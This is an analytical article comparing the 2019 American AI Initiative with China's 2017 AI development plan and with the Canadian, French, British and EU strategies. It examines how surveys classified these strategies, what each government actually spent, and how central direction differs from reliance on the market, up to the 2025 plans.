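# The American AI Initiative compared with China's 2017 plan and other national AI strategies

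## The strategies compared and the surveys that sort them

The American AI Initiative (the Initiative) is the United States federal government's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), which President Donald Trump launched on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859. It came fairly late, after Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan) that July, and France, the United Kingdom and the European Union followed in 2018.

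Comparisons usually set the Initiative against China's 2017 plan, and they tend to conclude that China directs and funds AI development, the United States leaves it to companies, and Europe focuses on ethics. Much of that picture comes from reading the founding documents side by side, or from surveys that use those documents to sort the strategies into types.

### The six documents

| Date | Strategy | Issuer | Form | Stated aim |
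|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | Government of Canada | Budget measure | Raise Canada's standing in AI research and training |
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council of China | Notice to ministries and provincial governments | Make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 |
| March 2018 | AI for Humanity | President and ministries of France | Presidential announcement | Strengthen French AI, open up public data, fund chosen sectors, regulate AI |
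| April 2018 | AI Sector Deal | UK government | Agreement with industry and universities | Make the UK a global centre for AI |
| December 2018 | Coordinated Plan on AI | European Commission | Joint plan with member states | Lead the world in advanced, ethical and secure AI |
| February 2019 | American AI Initiative | President of the United States | Executive order | Keep and extend American leadership in AI |

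None of the six is a law that binds companies, but they otherwise have little in common in form. Canada's strategy began as a budget item. The University of Waterloo's *Canada funds $125 million pan-Canadian artificial intelligence strategy* (2017) dates the announcement to 22 March. A week later, the Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) named the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, to deliver the strategy. It was meant to connect the research centres in Toronto–Waterloo, Montréal and Edmonton and draw companies to them.

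China's State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) as an instruction to provincial governments, ministries and institutions under direct central control, in notice number 35 of that year. China Justice Observer, a portal of Chinese legal texts, files it under government policy in *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017). According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council completed the text on 8 July and released it on 20 July. The plan has three steps, in which Chinese AI should keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, some of it should lead the world by 2025, and China should be the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each step also has an industry-size target, which is a goal for companies' output and not a budget.

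France and Britain each built on an outside report. President Emmanuel Macron presented the French strategy in a speech at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018, drawing largely on a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. The British government asked the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the former IBM executive Jérôme Pesenti to review the country's AI industry, and six months after their review it included many of their 18 recommendations in the Sector Deal.

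Unlike the other plans, the EU plan leaves much of the work to national governments. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), a yearly compilation of data from Stanford University, describes it as a set of commitments that the member states, Norway and Switzerland agreed on. One commitment was that member states should have their own strategies by mid-2019, which partly explains why so many European strategies appeared that year.

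### Principles and objectives of the American order

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) calls the Initiative "a coordinated Federal Government strategy" and bases it on five principles. The United States must:

- drive technological breakthroughs across government, industry and universities;
- develop technical standards and lower barriers to testing and deploying AI;
- train workers to develop and use it;
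- foster public trust and protect civil liberties, privacy and "American values";
- open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

The order then sets six objectives for federal agencies. They are to promote sustained investment in research and development (R&D), widen researchers' access to federal data, models and computing, and reduce barriers to the use of AI. They are also to ensure that technical standards resist attack and reflect federal priorities, train researchers and users, and carry out an action plan to protect the American advantage. Most of these objectives restate the order's five principles as tasks. Only the objective on federal data has no counterpart among the principles, and it receives some of the order's most detailed instructions.

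The text does not mention China, but observers still linked the order to China. In *Is Trump's AI executive order a Sputnik moment for the US?*, Sarah Dai of the South China Morning Post quoted Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, who placed the order in the context of growing competition with China. Paul Haswell, a technology lawyer, told Dai that much of the order looked like "window dressing".

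Two years later the AI Index still complained that the Initiative lacked specifics, including a timeline. It was right that Trump set no target dates for the strategy as a whole, as China did for 2020, 2025 and 2030, but he did set many deadlines for paperwork. The budget office had 90 days to ask the public which federal datasets it wanted improved and 180 days to issue a memorandum on regulating AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 180 days for a plan on technical standards, and the President's national security staff had 120 days for the protective action plan, which they could classify in full.

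### The surveys of 2018 and 2020

Whether the United States had an AI strategy before February 2019 depends on the definition. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a report for CIFAR, defined an AI strategy as a set of coordinated government policies with the clear objective of maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its costs for the economy and society. Tim Dutton, a Canadian policy researcher, called "coordinated" the key word. The US government was funding AI research and removing regulatory barriers without an overarching plan, so he put the United States in a group of countries with AI policies but no strategy, alongside only Russia. Trump's order supplied the missing coordination, at least on paper, about two months after the report came out on 6 December 2018.

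Dutton counted 18 strategies, Canada's among them, and divided them evenly. Nine were funded strategies, which named specific policies and money when governments first announced them. The other nine were guiding documents, which set objectives for later policy and came without funding. He then rated how much emphasis each strategy gave to eight policy areas:

- scientific research
- AI talent
- skills and the future of work
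- industrialization, meaning the uptake of AI by companies
- ethical standards
- data and digital infrastructure
- AI in government
- inclusion and social well-being

Industrialization was the top priority in eight strategies and research in seven. Only five strategies touched all eight areas, and inclusion came last.

Dutton used these ratings to sort the strategies into four types. Canada and South Korea had research and talent strategies. Australia, Denmark, Singapore and Taiwan concentrated on industrialization, while the British and French strategies were comprehensive. He put China in the fourth type, guiding documents. This class is odd because its members have in common a lack of funding at launch rather than a subject. The 2017 plan had goals in all eight areas, so by content it would belong near the British strategy. Dutton knew that the Chinese government had since announced and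 funded an AI industrial park in Beijing and released a high-school textbook on AI, but he counted neither because he coded only what each strategy contained on the day it was announced.

He displayed the ratings as a heat map, a grid in which darker shading means more emphasis. He warned that the shading compares policy areas only within one strategy, a limit that later users of such grids could easily miss. A pale square for a country that spends heavily may represent more money than a dark square for a country that spends little, so reading down a column to compare countries is not valid.

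The second edition, *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), tried to fix this by replacing relative emphasis with a specificity value from 0 to 5 for each policy area. It covered 28 strategies as of January 2020. A strategy gets a 4 or 5 for concrete measures, possibly with funding, and a 2 or 3 for broad goals or a promise to work out measures later. It gets a 1 if it only recognizes the area's importance and a 0 if it doesn't mention the area. Because the same rule applies to every strategy, readers can compare values across countries.

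The Initiative's treatment of AI in government shows how the rule works and where it is hard to apply. Johnny Kung, the lead author, defined the area as pilot programmes that use AI to improve administration and public services. The American profile has "N/A" under that heading, so the value is 0. But Trump's order also told a select committee to give technical advice on AI, the modernization of federal technology and "the delivery of digital services". Although this instruction is not a pilot programme, it is arguably a recognition that the area matters, and a reader who saw it that way would record a 1.

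Kung then let an algorithm group the strategies. Each one becomes a list of eight numbers, and the distance between two strategies *a* and *b* is the ordinary geometric one:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a₈ − b₈)²]

The algorithm starts with each strategy in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their two most distant members. Large gaps count heavily because the differences in scores are squared. Two strategies that agree in seven areas but score 0 and 5 in the eighth are 5 apart, while two that differ by one point in all eight areas are about 2.8 apart. A strategy that omits one subject can therefore end up further from the others than one that is slightly vague about everything.

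The strategies fell into three clusters: those focused on R&D, those that were comprehensive but less specific, and those that were both comprehensive and specific. Kung named Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan as members of the R&D cluster and observed that newer strategies tended to be comprehensive. The commentary assigns neither the United States nor China to a cluster by name. Their breadth suggests that each belongs to one of the two comprehensive clusters, since the United States has entries in seven areas and China in eight, compared with four for Canada. In the heat map of the results, China is ninth of the 28 rows and the United States thirteenth, with Russia, Qatar and France between them. Row order is only a loose guide to similarity, because any branch of the clustering tree can be flipped without changing the clusters.

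### The Brookings clusters of 2023

By the end of 2023 more countries had strategies. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) sorted 34 of them in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They used six attributes: data management, algorithmic management (ethics, bias, transparency and trust), AI governance, capacity development, target industries and public services. For each attribute, they noted which components a strategy discussed, then assigned the country to the high, medium or low cluster, whichever was nearest.

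The United States scored high on all six and Canada low on all six. China scored high on data, governance and industries, medium on capacity and low on algorithms. These results are hard to reconcile with the article's opening, where Denford and colleagues recall their earlier finding that China focused almost exclusively on R&D and made little effort to limit harm. In the new analysis, China shares the top governance cluster with the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, and its capacity plans emphasise education more than R&D. The low score on algorithms is also puzzling. It means the coders found no discussion of ethics in the Chinese strategy, although the 2017 plan has goals for ethical norms at each of its three steps.

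Denford and colleagues found the American strategy to be one of the most complete, whereas the AI Index had found the Initiative short of specifics. Both findings can be true, because Denford and colleagues recorded whether a topic was present, not how concrete the measures were. They compared the American strategy to a restaurant with the fullest menu, added that not every dish need be good, and called the plans in general "heavily aspirational".

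### What coding a text leaves out

All three surveys are now out of date, and they didn't count quite the same things. Dutton treated Australia's budget money for AI as a funded strategy, while Kung listed Australia among the countries still writing one. For Singapore, Kung coded a 2017 research programme and found nothing in four of the eight areas, while the AI Index used a 2019 national strategy with projects in transport, health care, education and other fields. Canada's low marks from Brookings fit its 2017 strategy. That first phase was over by 2023, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes a successor with pillars for commercialization and standards as well as talent and research.

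It can be unclear which text to code even for a single country. The AI Index lists defence as one of four sectors that the French strategy targets. Those four come from Villani's report, but Macron mentioned only health care and transport, as Dutton's online article *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (June 2018) notes. Denford and colleagues found no country with plans for AI in defence. They did not believe this result, because they had earlier estimated that the US Department of Defense accounted for about 85% of federal AI spending in 2022.

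Sorting by policy area also strips passages of their context. Kung's profile of China has one entry under inclusion, "Maintain social stability". In the 2017 plan, that phrase belongs to a passage on using AI to give early warning of threats to social security and to track changes in group psychology. This is closer to surveillance than to inclusion. In the profile of the European Union, the three entries under data and digital infrastructure mistakenly repeat the three under research word for word. Such errors hardly matter for a survey of 28 strategies, but they can matter a good deal to someone comparing two.

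The largest gap is between what governments put on paper and what they carried out. Kung did not try to close it, and the second edition lists how far governments had followed through as its first question for later research. Two tasks in Trump's order, both due within 180 days, get equal credit in a survey that codes the order, although they were finished more than a year apart. NIST published its plan for technical standards on time, in August 2019. The budget office issued the final version of its memorandum on regulation in November 2020, about fifteen months late.

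## What each government promised to spend

Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union each said how much they would spend on their AI strategies. Trump and the State Council gave no total in their founding documents, so Kung entered "N/A" under funding for both the United States and China, although both governments were spending on AI research. The claim that China funds AI while the United States leaves it to companies therefore needs evidence from budgets.

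### The American order and the federal budget

Only Congress can provide new federal money, so Trump's executive order could only direct how agencies used their existing funds and what they requested next. In section 4 of the order, he told the heads of agencies that perform or fund research to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority" in their budgets for fiscal year 2020, which began in October 2019, and for later years. They had to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", but the order set no minimum or percentage.

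The instructions on reporting were firmer. Each year, agencies had to explain how they planned to give AI priority. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they also had to list the programmes concerned and estimate the spending on each. The reports went through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research.

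Section 10 made the order "subject to the availability of appropriations" and left the budget office's powers over budget proposals untouched. An agency that wanted more money for AI still had to persuade the budget office and then Congress. Trump redirected only existing resources. Six departments and agencies, including Defense and Energy, had to favour AI projects when allocating time on their supercomputers, and agencies that give educational grants had to consider AI a priority within their current fellowships.

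Axios' *Trump to lay out an AI plan*, published just before Trump signed the order, reported that the administration had announced no new resources in an area where the United States "lags significantly behind China". Wendy Anderson, a former Pentagon chief of staff then working for an AI company, told Axios that an order without details, deadlines and funding might be worse than no order.

Federal research spending was already large. In 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, announced a multi-year programme worth $2 billion (AIwire, 2019). But in February 2019 nobody knew the total because no one had added up the spending by agency.

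The reporting rule led to the first official figure in September 2019, when the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) listed a request for $973.5 million for civilian AI research, half of it for the National Science Foundation. The Pentagon's figures were not public, but Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer, put defence investment at nearly $1 billion in a speech reported by Federal Budget IQ (2019). Federal News Network described the civilian sum as nearly double what the government had spent three years earlier. Experts quoted in a news story republished by CNAS (2019) still thought it was too little to keep the American lead over China.

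About two thirds of the $973.5 million, $654.4 million, was for research mainly about AI, which NITRD calls core AI. The rest was for the AI content of other work, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. Only the core figure is available for years before the order, so it is the better test of whether spending rose. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) continues the series and now includes Pentagon spending, which the last three rows below subtract to keep the series civilian.

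| Fiscal year | Civilian core AI research, US$ million |
|---|---|
| 2018, actual | 560 |
| 2019, estimate | 644 |
| 2020, request | 654 |
| 2021, request | 912 |
| 2024, actual | 1,555 |
| 2025, estimate | 1,604 |
| 2026, request | 1,252 |

Spending rose, but not immediately. Funding for core AI research grew by 15% in the year before Trump's fiscal 2020 budget request, which would have raised it by less than 2%. The request included a 14% cut to core AI research at the National Institutes of Health, from $236.7 million to $202.5 million. But Trump sent it to Congress only a month after signing the order, which left agencies little time to change their plans.

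In its next budget, the White House promised to double civilian research spending on AI and quantum information science by 2022. According to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, the fiscal 2021 request for AI was $1.5 billion, 54.3% above the previous request and 34.4% above what Congress had enacted for fiscal 2020. These figures imply that Congress had provided about $1.1 billion, more than Trump had requested. By fiscal 2023, actual spending had reached $3.12 billion on NITRD's count, although that total includes several defence offices.

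Some of the growth may be relabelling, since agencies ordered to make AI a priority have a reason to describe existing projects as AI. The Department of Agriculture's AI budget rose from $1.3 million in the 2020 request to $102 million in 2024, and that of Veterans Affairs from $5.2 million to $47 million. But these two departments account for only about a sixth of the civilian increase, and core AI research at the National Science Foundation more than doubled. The Initiative's effect on spending is harder to determine, because spending was already growing before the order and Congress decided the amounts.

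### Making the headline sums comparable

The other four governments announced these sums:

- Canada: C$125 million
- France: €1.5 billion over five years
- United Kingdom: £950 million from government, industry and universities
- European Union: at least €1 billion a year for research, plus at least €4.9 billion for other measures

Read as they stand, they put the EU first, then France, the UK and Canada. But they cover different periods, different contributors and populations of very different sizes. A fairer measure is the new public money per resident per year:

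m = (T − P − E) / (y × n)

Here T is the headline total, P is private money, E is money from existing budgets, y is the number of years and n is the population.

The British deal changes most under this formula. The government divided the total into up to £603 million of newly allocated money and up to £342 million from existing budgets. It also credited private companies with almost £300 million. If the existing and private money don't overlap, subtracting both leaves about £310 million of new public money, a third of the headline total. The deal's measures had no common end date, but if spread over five years, the remainder comes to about £62 million a year, or US$80 million at the exchange rate that Kung used. That is $1.20 a year for each of 66 million residents.

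The EU figure needs a different correction because the two sums behind it probably overlap. Kung's breakdown of the €4.9 billion includes €1.5 billion for testing sites, €900 million for innovation hubs and €700 million for advanced skills, all to be spent after 2020. The €1 billion a year was to come from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, two programmes in the EU budget for 2021 to 2027, and Digital Europe was also meant to fund testing sites, hubs and skills. That budget did not exist yet when the Commission published its plan in December 2018. A cautious estimate would include only the €1 billion a year, while a generous one would add the €4.9 billion, spread over the nine years from 2019 to 2027.

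Canada's C$125 million was new federal money for five years, so no earlier funding has to be subtracted from it. The French sum was also public money, but Kung's entry does not separate new money from old, so the French figure is the maximum that could have been new.

| | Headline, US$ million a year | Per resident | New public money, US$ million a year | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 340 | $5.10 | at most 340 | at most $5.10 |
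| United Kingdom | 248 | $3.80 | 80 | $1.20 |
| European Union | 1,700 | $3.30 | 1,100 | $2.10 |
| Canada | 19 | $0.50 | 19 | $0.50 |

Dividing by population moves France to the top and drops the EU from first to third. Removing private and existing money then puts the EU back above the UK. Canada, which had the first strategy and a strong reputation in AI research, is last on every measure. The order in the final column is fairly robust. The UK stays between the EU and Canada whether its money lasted three years or ten, and France stays first unless more than half of its €1.5 billion was existing money. The EU's spending complicates the comparison because it also benefited the French and British, in addition to what their own governments spent.

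The Initiative scores zero on this measure because Trump attached no new money to it. Counting the whole increase in core AI research in the first budget request after the order, about $10 million, would raise the figure to only three cents per American. The full civilian request of $973.5 million was about $3 per American, more than the new public money in any of these strategies except the French. But the $3 figure counts a whole research budget, while the table counts only the sums announced with each strategy. It leaves out the ordinary grants through which Canada, France and Britain also paid for AI research.

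### What China spends

Three kinds of figure circulate as Chinese government spending on AI, and only one of them is close to a research budget.

The industry-size targets in the 2017 plan are the least suitable measure of government spending, because companies would reach them mostly through sales to customers.

Local government funds are closer to public money, but their announced sizes are unreliable. In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced an AI fund of about $16 billion, more than 16 times the American civilian request for fiscal 2020. Such funds, called guidance funds, start with some state capital and try to raise the rest from companies, banks and other investors. The announced size is a fundraising target, often spread over many years. A 2021 study by Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that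 many guidance funds raised far less than announced. The funds also buy stakes in companies, so they may get some of their money back, whereas a research grant isn't repaid.

The NITRD figures are best compared with China's central research budgets, which include grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the science ministry's research programmes. The 2017 plan did not set a total for these budgets. The State Council instead told officials to make full use of existing funds and to attract money from companies, which is fairly similar to Trump's approach in section 4.

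Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated China's public spending on AI research and development for CSET in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending: Provisional Findings* (2019). They used published budgets and grant information where these existed, and extrapolated where they did not. Their estimate for 2018 was $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, with $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian research and $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion for defence. They had only low to moderate confidence in these figures, but were more confident that China was not spending the tens of billions a year that some commentators had suggested. They concluded that Chinese spending was of the same order of magnitude as American spending.

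The official American figures from the same year broadly support this. Adding Kratsios's nearly $1 billion for defence to the civilian request gives about $2 billion, the bottom of the Chinese range. China may therefore have spent anywhere from the same amount as the United States to four times as much. Chinese spending on civilian research was between $1.20 and $4.10 per resident, against about $3 in the United States. Because salaries were lower in China, each dollar would have paid for more research. Still, the estimate gives little support to the February 2019 claim that the United States lagged significantly behind.

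In 2025 Bank of America forecast that AI capital spending in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion yuan, about $56 billion, from government. That upper government figure is more than six times the top of the CSET range. However, the forecast covers data centres, chips and power supply, whereas Acharya and Arnold estimated research spending. Spending on such infrastructure has also grown enormously since 2018, so the forecast does not show that their estimate was wrong.

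### Commitments in 2025 and 2026

The shift from research to infrastructure also changed what other governments promised, most clearly in Canada. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives no overall total, but its largest new items are C$700 million for affordable computing for smaller companies, C$500 million for a fund to invest in growing technology firms and C$500 million for regional programmes that help businesses adopt AI. The items presented as new add up to about C$2.4 billion. The total may be nearer C$2.2 billion, because a C$200 million health mission could be the same money as two C$100 million health-data projects.

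If Canada spends the new money over five years, it will spend at least 17 times as much a year as under the 2017 strategy, before adjusting for inflation. The document also lists more than C$5.6 billion in earlier commitments, including over C$2 billion for computing and C$1.7 billion to attract talent in all fields. All the figures in it add up to more than three times the new money. The Canadian government counts C$3.1 billion of venture capital for AI in 2025, roughly seven times the new public money per year.

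Although AI is a priority in the United States, Trump's fiscal 2026 budget proposed cutting civilian core AI research by 22% from the 2025 estimate. The budget requested $2.8 billion for AI research across civilian and defence agencies. The National Science and Technology Council's tables show federal computing research as a whole falling by 33%, so AI's share of it would grow. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the request for all federal research fell by 6%. Congress can refuse the proposed cuts.

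Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reports that, for the next budget cycle, the administration again told agencies to put AI at the top of their research plans, much as Trump had in section 4 of his 2019 executive order. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the budget that followed combined $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers with a 10% cut to non-defence research.

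European leaders now announce much larger sums, but a larger share of the money is private. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, three quarters of it from companies. Macron announced €109 billion for France in the same week, mostly from private and foreign investors. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, planned to put up to €10 billion into AI by 2029. In Britain, the government set aside £2 billion for AI in its June 2025 spending review, and American technology companies pledged £31 billion that September. The deductions that reduced the 2018 British deal to a third of its headline figure would reduce most of these totals by an even larger proportion.

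China set up a state-backed AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in January 2025. That month Trump hosted the White House announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The companies and their investors were to provide the money, although Stargate is often listed with government programmes because Trump presented it.

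The two countries differ most in private investment. The 2025 edition of the AI Index put 2024 private investment in AI at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. The American sum was nearly 50 times what the federal government, including the Pentagon, spent on core AI research that fiscal year. The Chinese sum was only slightly above the top of CSET's range for public research spending in 2018. But the AI Index counts money that investors put into AI companies and leaves out what large companies spend on their own data centres. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years.

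## Central direction and reliance on the market

The usual account is that Chinese officials decide what AI to build and companies carry out their decisions, while American officials remove obstacles for companies that decide for themselves. Budgets can't confirm this because they show only who pays, but the founding documents partly support it. The State Council set numerical goals for a whole industry, while Trump set tasks only for federal agencies.

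### The chain of command in China

The State Council put a leading small group on science and technology reform in overall charge of the 2017 plan. President Xi Jinping influences the ministries through such coordinating bodies. Under this group, according to DigiChina's translation of the plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology was to run the major research projects and house an AI Plan Implementation Office, while an advisory committee studied long-term questions. The State Council also asked for annual implementation plans, regular assessments, and local trials that other places could copy.

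Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, report that 15 other agencies joined the ministry in the new office and that three organisations of the People's Liberation Army had seats there. The advisory committee had 27 members, most of them from the national academies of science and engineering and five from companies.

Ministries then wrote their own plans. The industry ministry's plan for 2018 to 2020 set specific targets (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018). By 2020, facial recognition had to reach a detection rate of 97% in complex moving scenes, translation software had to be 85% accurate between Chinese and English, and new neural network chips had to perform 128 trillion operations a second. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and other cities also issued plans, as did several provinces.

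The State Council's own numbers were industry-size targets:

| By | Core AI industry, RMB | Related industries, RMB | Yearly growth needed in the core industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion | 115% from 2017 |
| 2025 | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion | 22% from 2020 |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion | 20% from 2025 |

The growth rates are calculated from a base of RMB 15 billion in 2017, a market research firm's estimate that *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) used to gauge the plan's ambition. The first stage was by far the hardest because the core industry had to grow tenfold in three years.

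Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, also pointed out that the targets are for gross output, which includes sales to other industries as well as to final users. If an AI company sells driving software to a carmaker, the software counts once in the core industry and again in the price of the car. The line between core and related industries is also unclear, so officials could get closer to a target by reclassifying companies.

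### The American order

Trump put the Initiative under the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, part of the White House's National Science and Technology Council. The committee's co-chairs chose which agencies had to carry out the order, which gave no instructions to states or companies. The order defined "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI".

The most detailed tasks concerned federal data. All agencies had to search their datasets and models for material that outside researchers could use, and give priority to the improvements those researchers requested. The budget office had 90 days to investigate what kept researchers from using federal data, and 120 days to update its guidance on inventories of the government's data and source code. Within 180 days, agencies had to consider how to improve the datasets researchers wanted most. They also had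 to identify obstacles such as privacy, poor documentation and the security risks of combining datasets.

The select committee had 180 days to recommend how federally funded researchers could make better use of cloud computing services. In its memorandum on regulation, the budget office had to consider ways to lower barriers to the use of AI, and regulators then had another 180 days to submit plans that followed the memorandum.

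The action plan to protect American technology relied least on the market. Once Trump approved it, the agencies concerned had to apply it to all their AI activities, including their other work under the order. When agencies gave priority to AI in fellowships and training programmes, they also had to prefer American citizens where the law allowed.

The AI Index's criticism about missing specifics applies even to the tasks with deadlines, because they set no measurable goals for outcomes. An agency that must "consider methods" of improving a dataset can meet its deadline by considering them, even if no one ever uses the data. Two years after the order, the Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (2021) still urged the United States to develop and fund a more proactive strategy. China's targets are numerical, but they are not much easier to check because the core industry has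 no settled definition.

### Canada and Europe

The other four governments used methods that fell between setting targets for an industry and giving orders to agencies. Canada paid a research charity to deliver its strategy, which kept officials at a distance from the research. Britain negotiated a deal in which companies and the government each made promises. The European Commission asked national governments to write their own strategies, much as the State Council expected provinces to do, but it had no say over the careers of the officials who wrote them.

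Macron came closer to Chinese practice by choosing sectors such as health care and transport for special support, but he did not build a comparable chain of command. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a report from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, found that France still lacks central structures for governing AI and spreads the work across existing bodies.

### The market principle in the 2017 plan

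"Market-Dominant" is one of the 2017 plan's four basic principles. Under it, the State Council let companies choose the technology and gave them the main role in developing standards for commercial products. The government was to plan and guide, support companies, protect security, regulate the market and write ethical rules.

China's 2017 plan gives the state a large role. One of its four principles praises the socialist system's ability "to concentrate forces to do major undertakings", and the plan lists hundreds of technologies that officials wanted. But it leaves companies much more freedom than the usual contrast with the United States suggests.

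The plan's translators disagreed about how seriously to take it. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) presents three separate readings. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because a moon landing is one clear goal and the State Council had many goals and few ideas about how to reach them. He thought some passages were included only to avoid conflict among ministries. Even so, he expected considerable resources to follow, since officials had put real political capital into the drafting.

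Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought China's 2017 plan benefited the science ministry, which was losing influence, by tying AI to almost every programme in the ministry's field. They doubted that officials would lead AI development, because companies held the data and could pay more for the best researchers. Elsa Kania was more impressed with the plan. She pointed to its detailed research agenda and funding, and thought China might overtake the United States.

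Ding called the "top-down and monolithic" picture of Chinese AI policy a myth, partly because the ministries were competing. A 2016 plan had given four agencies the job of advancing the AI industry. In the 2017 plan, the State Council put the implementation office in one of them, the science ministry, and did not mention the other three. Within five months, one of those three, the industry ministry, issued the three-year plan with its own product targets. Another, the planning commission, could award grants quickly from its large discretionary budget, according to Triolo and Goodrich.

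Ding also described areas where the central government kept more control. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to develop an AI chip, due in 2021, that would be 20 times better than Nvidia's M40 in performance and energy efficiency. The central government was also exploring ways to gain more influence over large technology companies, through Communist Party committees inside them and special shares with management rights.

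### How local officials and companies responded

MacroPolo's *How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) contrasts the 2017 plan with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state-owned companies mostly built. For AI, the central government issued what MacroPolo, a research group on the Chinese economy, called a "wish list". The plan's English translation has 530 words on strategic objectives and 6,704 in its list of tasks. An ambitious mayor could pick the tasks that suited the city and pursue them with subsidies, public contracts and demonstration projects, in the hope of promotion.

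A branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras, and a university in Shandong opened a research centre for medical and marine AI. MacroPolo expected the local projects to waste tens of billions of dollars. It acknowledged that the Communist Party's criteria for promotion are secret, so the link between AI projects and officials' careers is an inference from how officials behave.

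Local governments' targets are stronger evidence. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Ding found that more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. Their 2020 targets for the core AI industry added up to RMB 429 billion, nearly three times the national target of about RMB 150 billion. Some of the excess may come from different definitions of core AI, but the local targets look more like the result of local governments trying to outdo one another than of Beijing dividing its target among the provinces.

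Hangzhou and Hefei already had AI policies when the State Council released its 2017 plan, and Tianjin had announced a fund for AI companies a month earlier. The plan can't have caused all the local activity that followed it, but the number of provincial policies issued in the next 18 months suggests that it caused a good part.

Companies had even more of a head start. In November 2017 the science ministry named four of them to a "national team" and assigned each a field: self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and voice recognition to iFlytek. Triolo and Goodrich observed that none of these projects was new and that officials seemed keen to take credit for them. They also thought Chinese companies together very likely spent more on AI research than the government, though they had no official total to check this against.

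### The plans of 2025

Congress gave the Initiative a basis in law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act created a coordinating office in the White House, a committee of agencies and an outside advisory committee, so the Initiative no longer depended on one president's order. Like Trump's order, the act set no target for the size of the industry.

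Trump's second administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*, the plan has more than 90 federal actions in three groups: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) names lead agencies for actions and would keep federal AI money away from states whose AI rules the administration considers burdensome. The 2019 order mentioned state governments only as possible partners for federal research agencies.

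China's State Council released its AI Plus policy on 26 August. The policy is addressed to every province and ministry, as shown in CSET's translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). Its main targets are now for the use of AI rather than output. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) lists a penetration rate above 70% for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

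ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* says there is no objective way to measure these rates, but expects them to push officials into starting programmes anyway. The follow-up plans fit that expectation. The manufacturing plan, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The planning commission and the energy administration have issued another plan for energy.

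The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) argues that the American plan now resembles the approach China has taken since 2017. Both governments want to secure the whole AI supply chain and get every industry and level of government to adopt AI. Chinese policy treats data, algorithms, computing power and talent as the four inputs to AI. Trump's plan has measures for all but talent, which divides his supporters because it raises the issue of visas for foreign workers. The Diplomat calls the plan a de facto industrial policy and finds much of it already in President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI.

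China may also have borrowed from the United States. Ding cited analysts who saw similarities between the 2017 plan and three Obama administration reports on AI, the first published in October 2016. Other governments have also moved toward a larger role for the state. According to the OECD's summary, Canada's 2026 strategy includes sovereign computing infrastructure and help for Canadian AI companies to grow.

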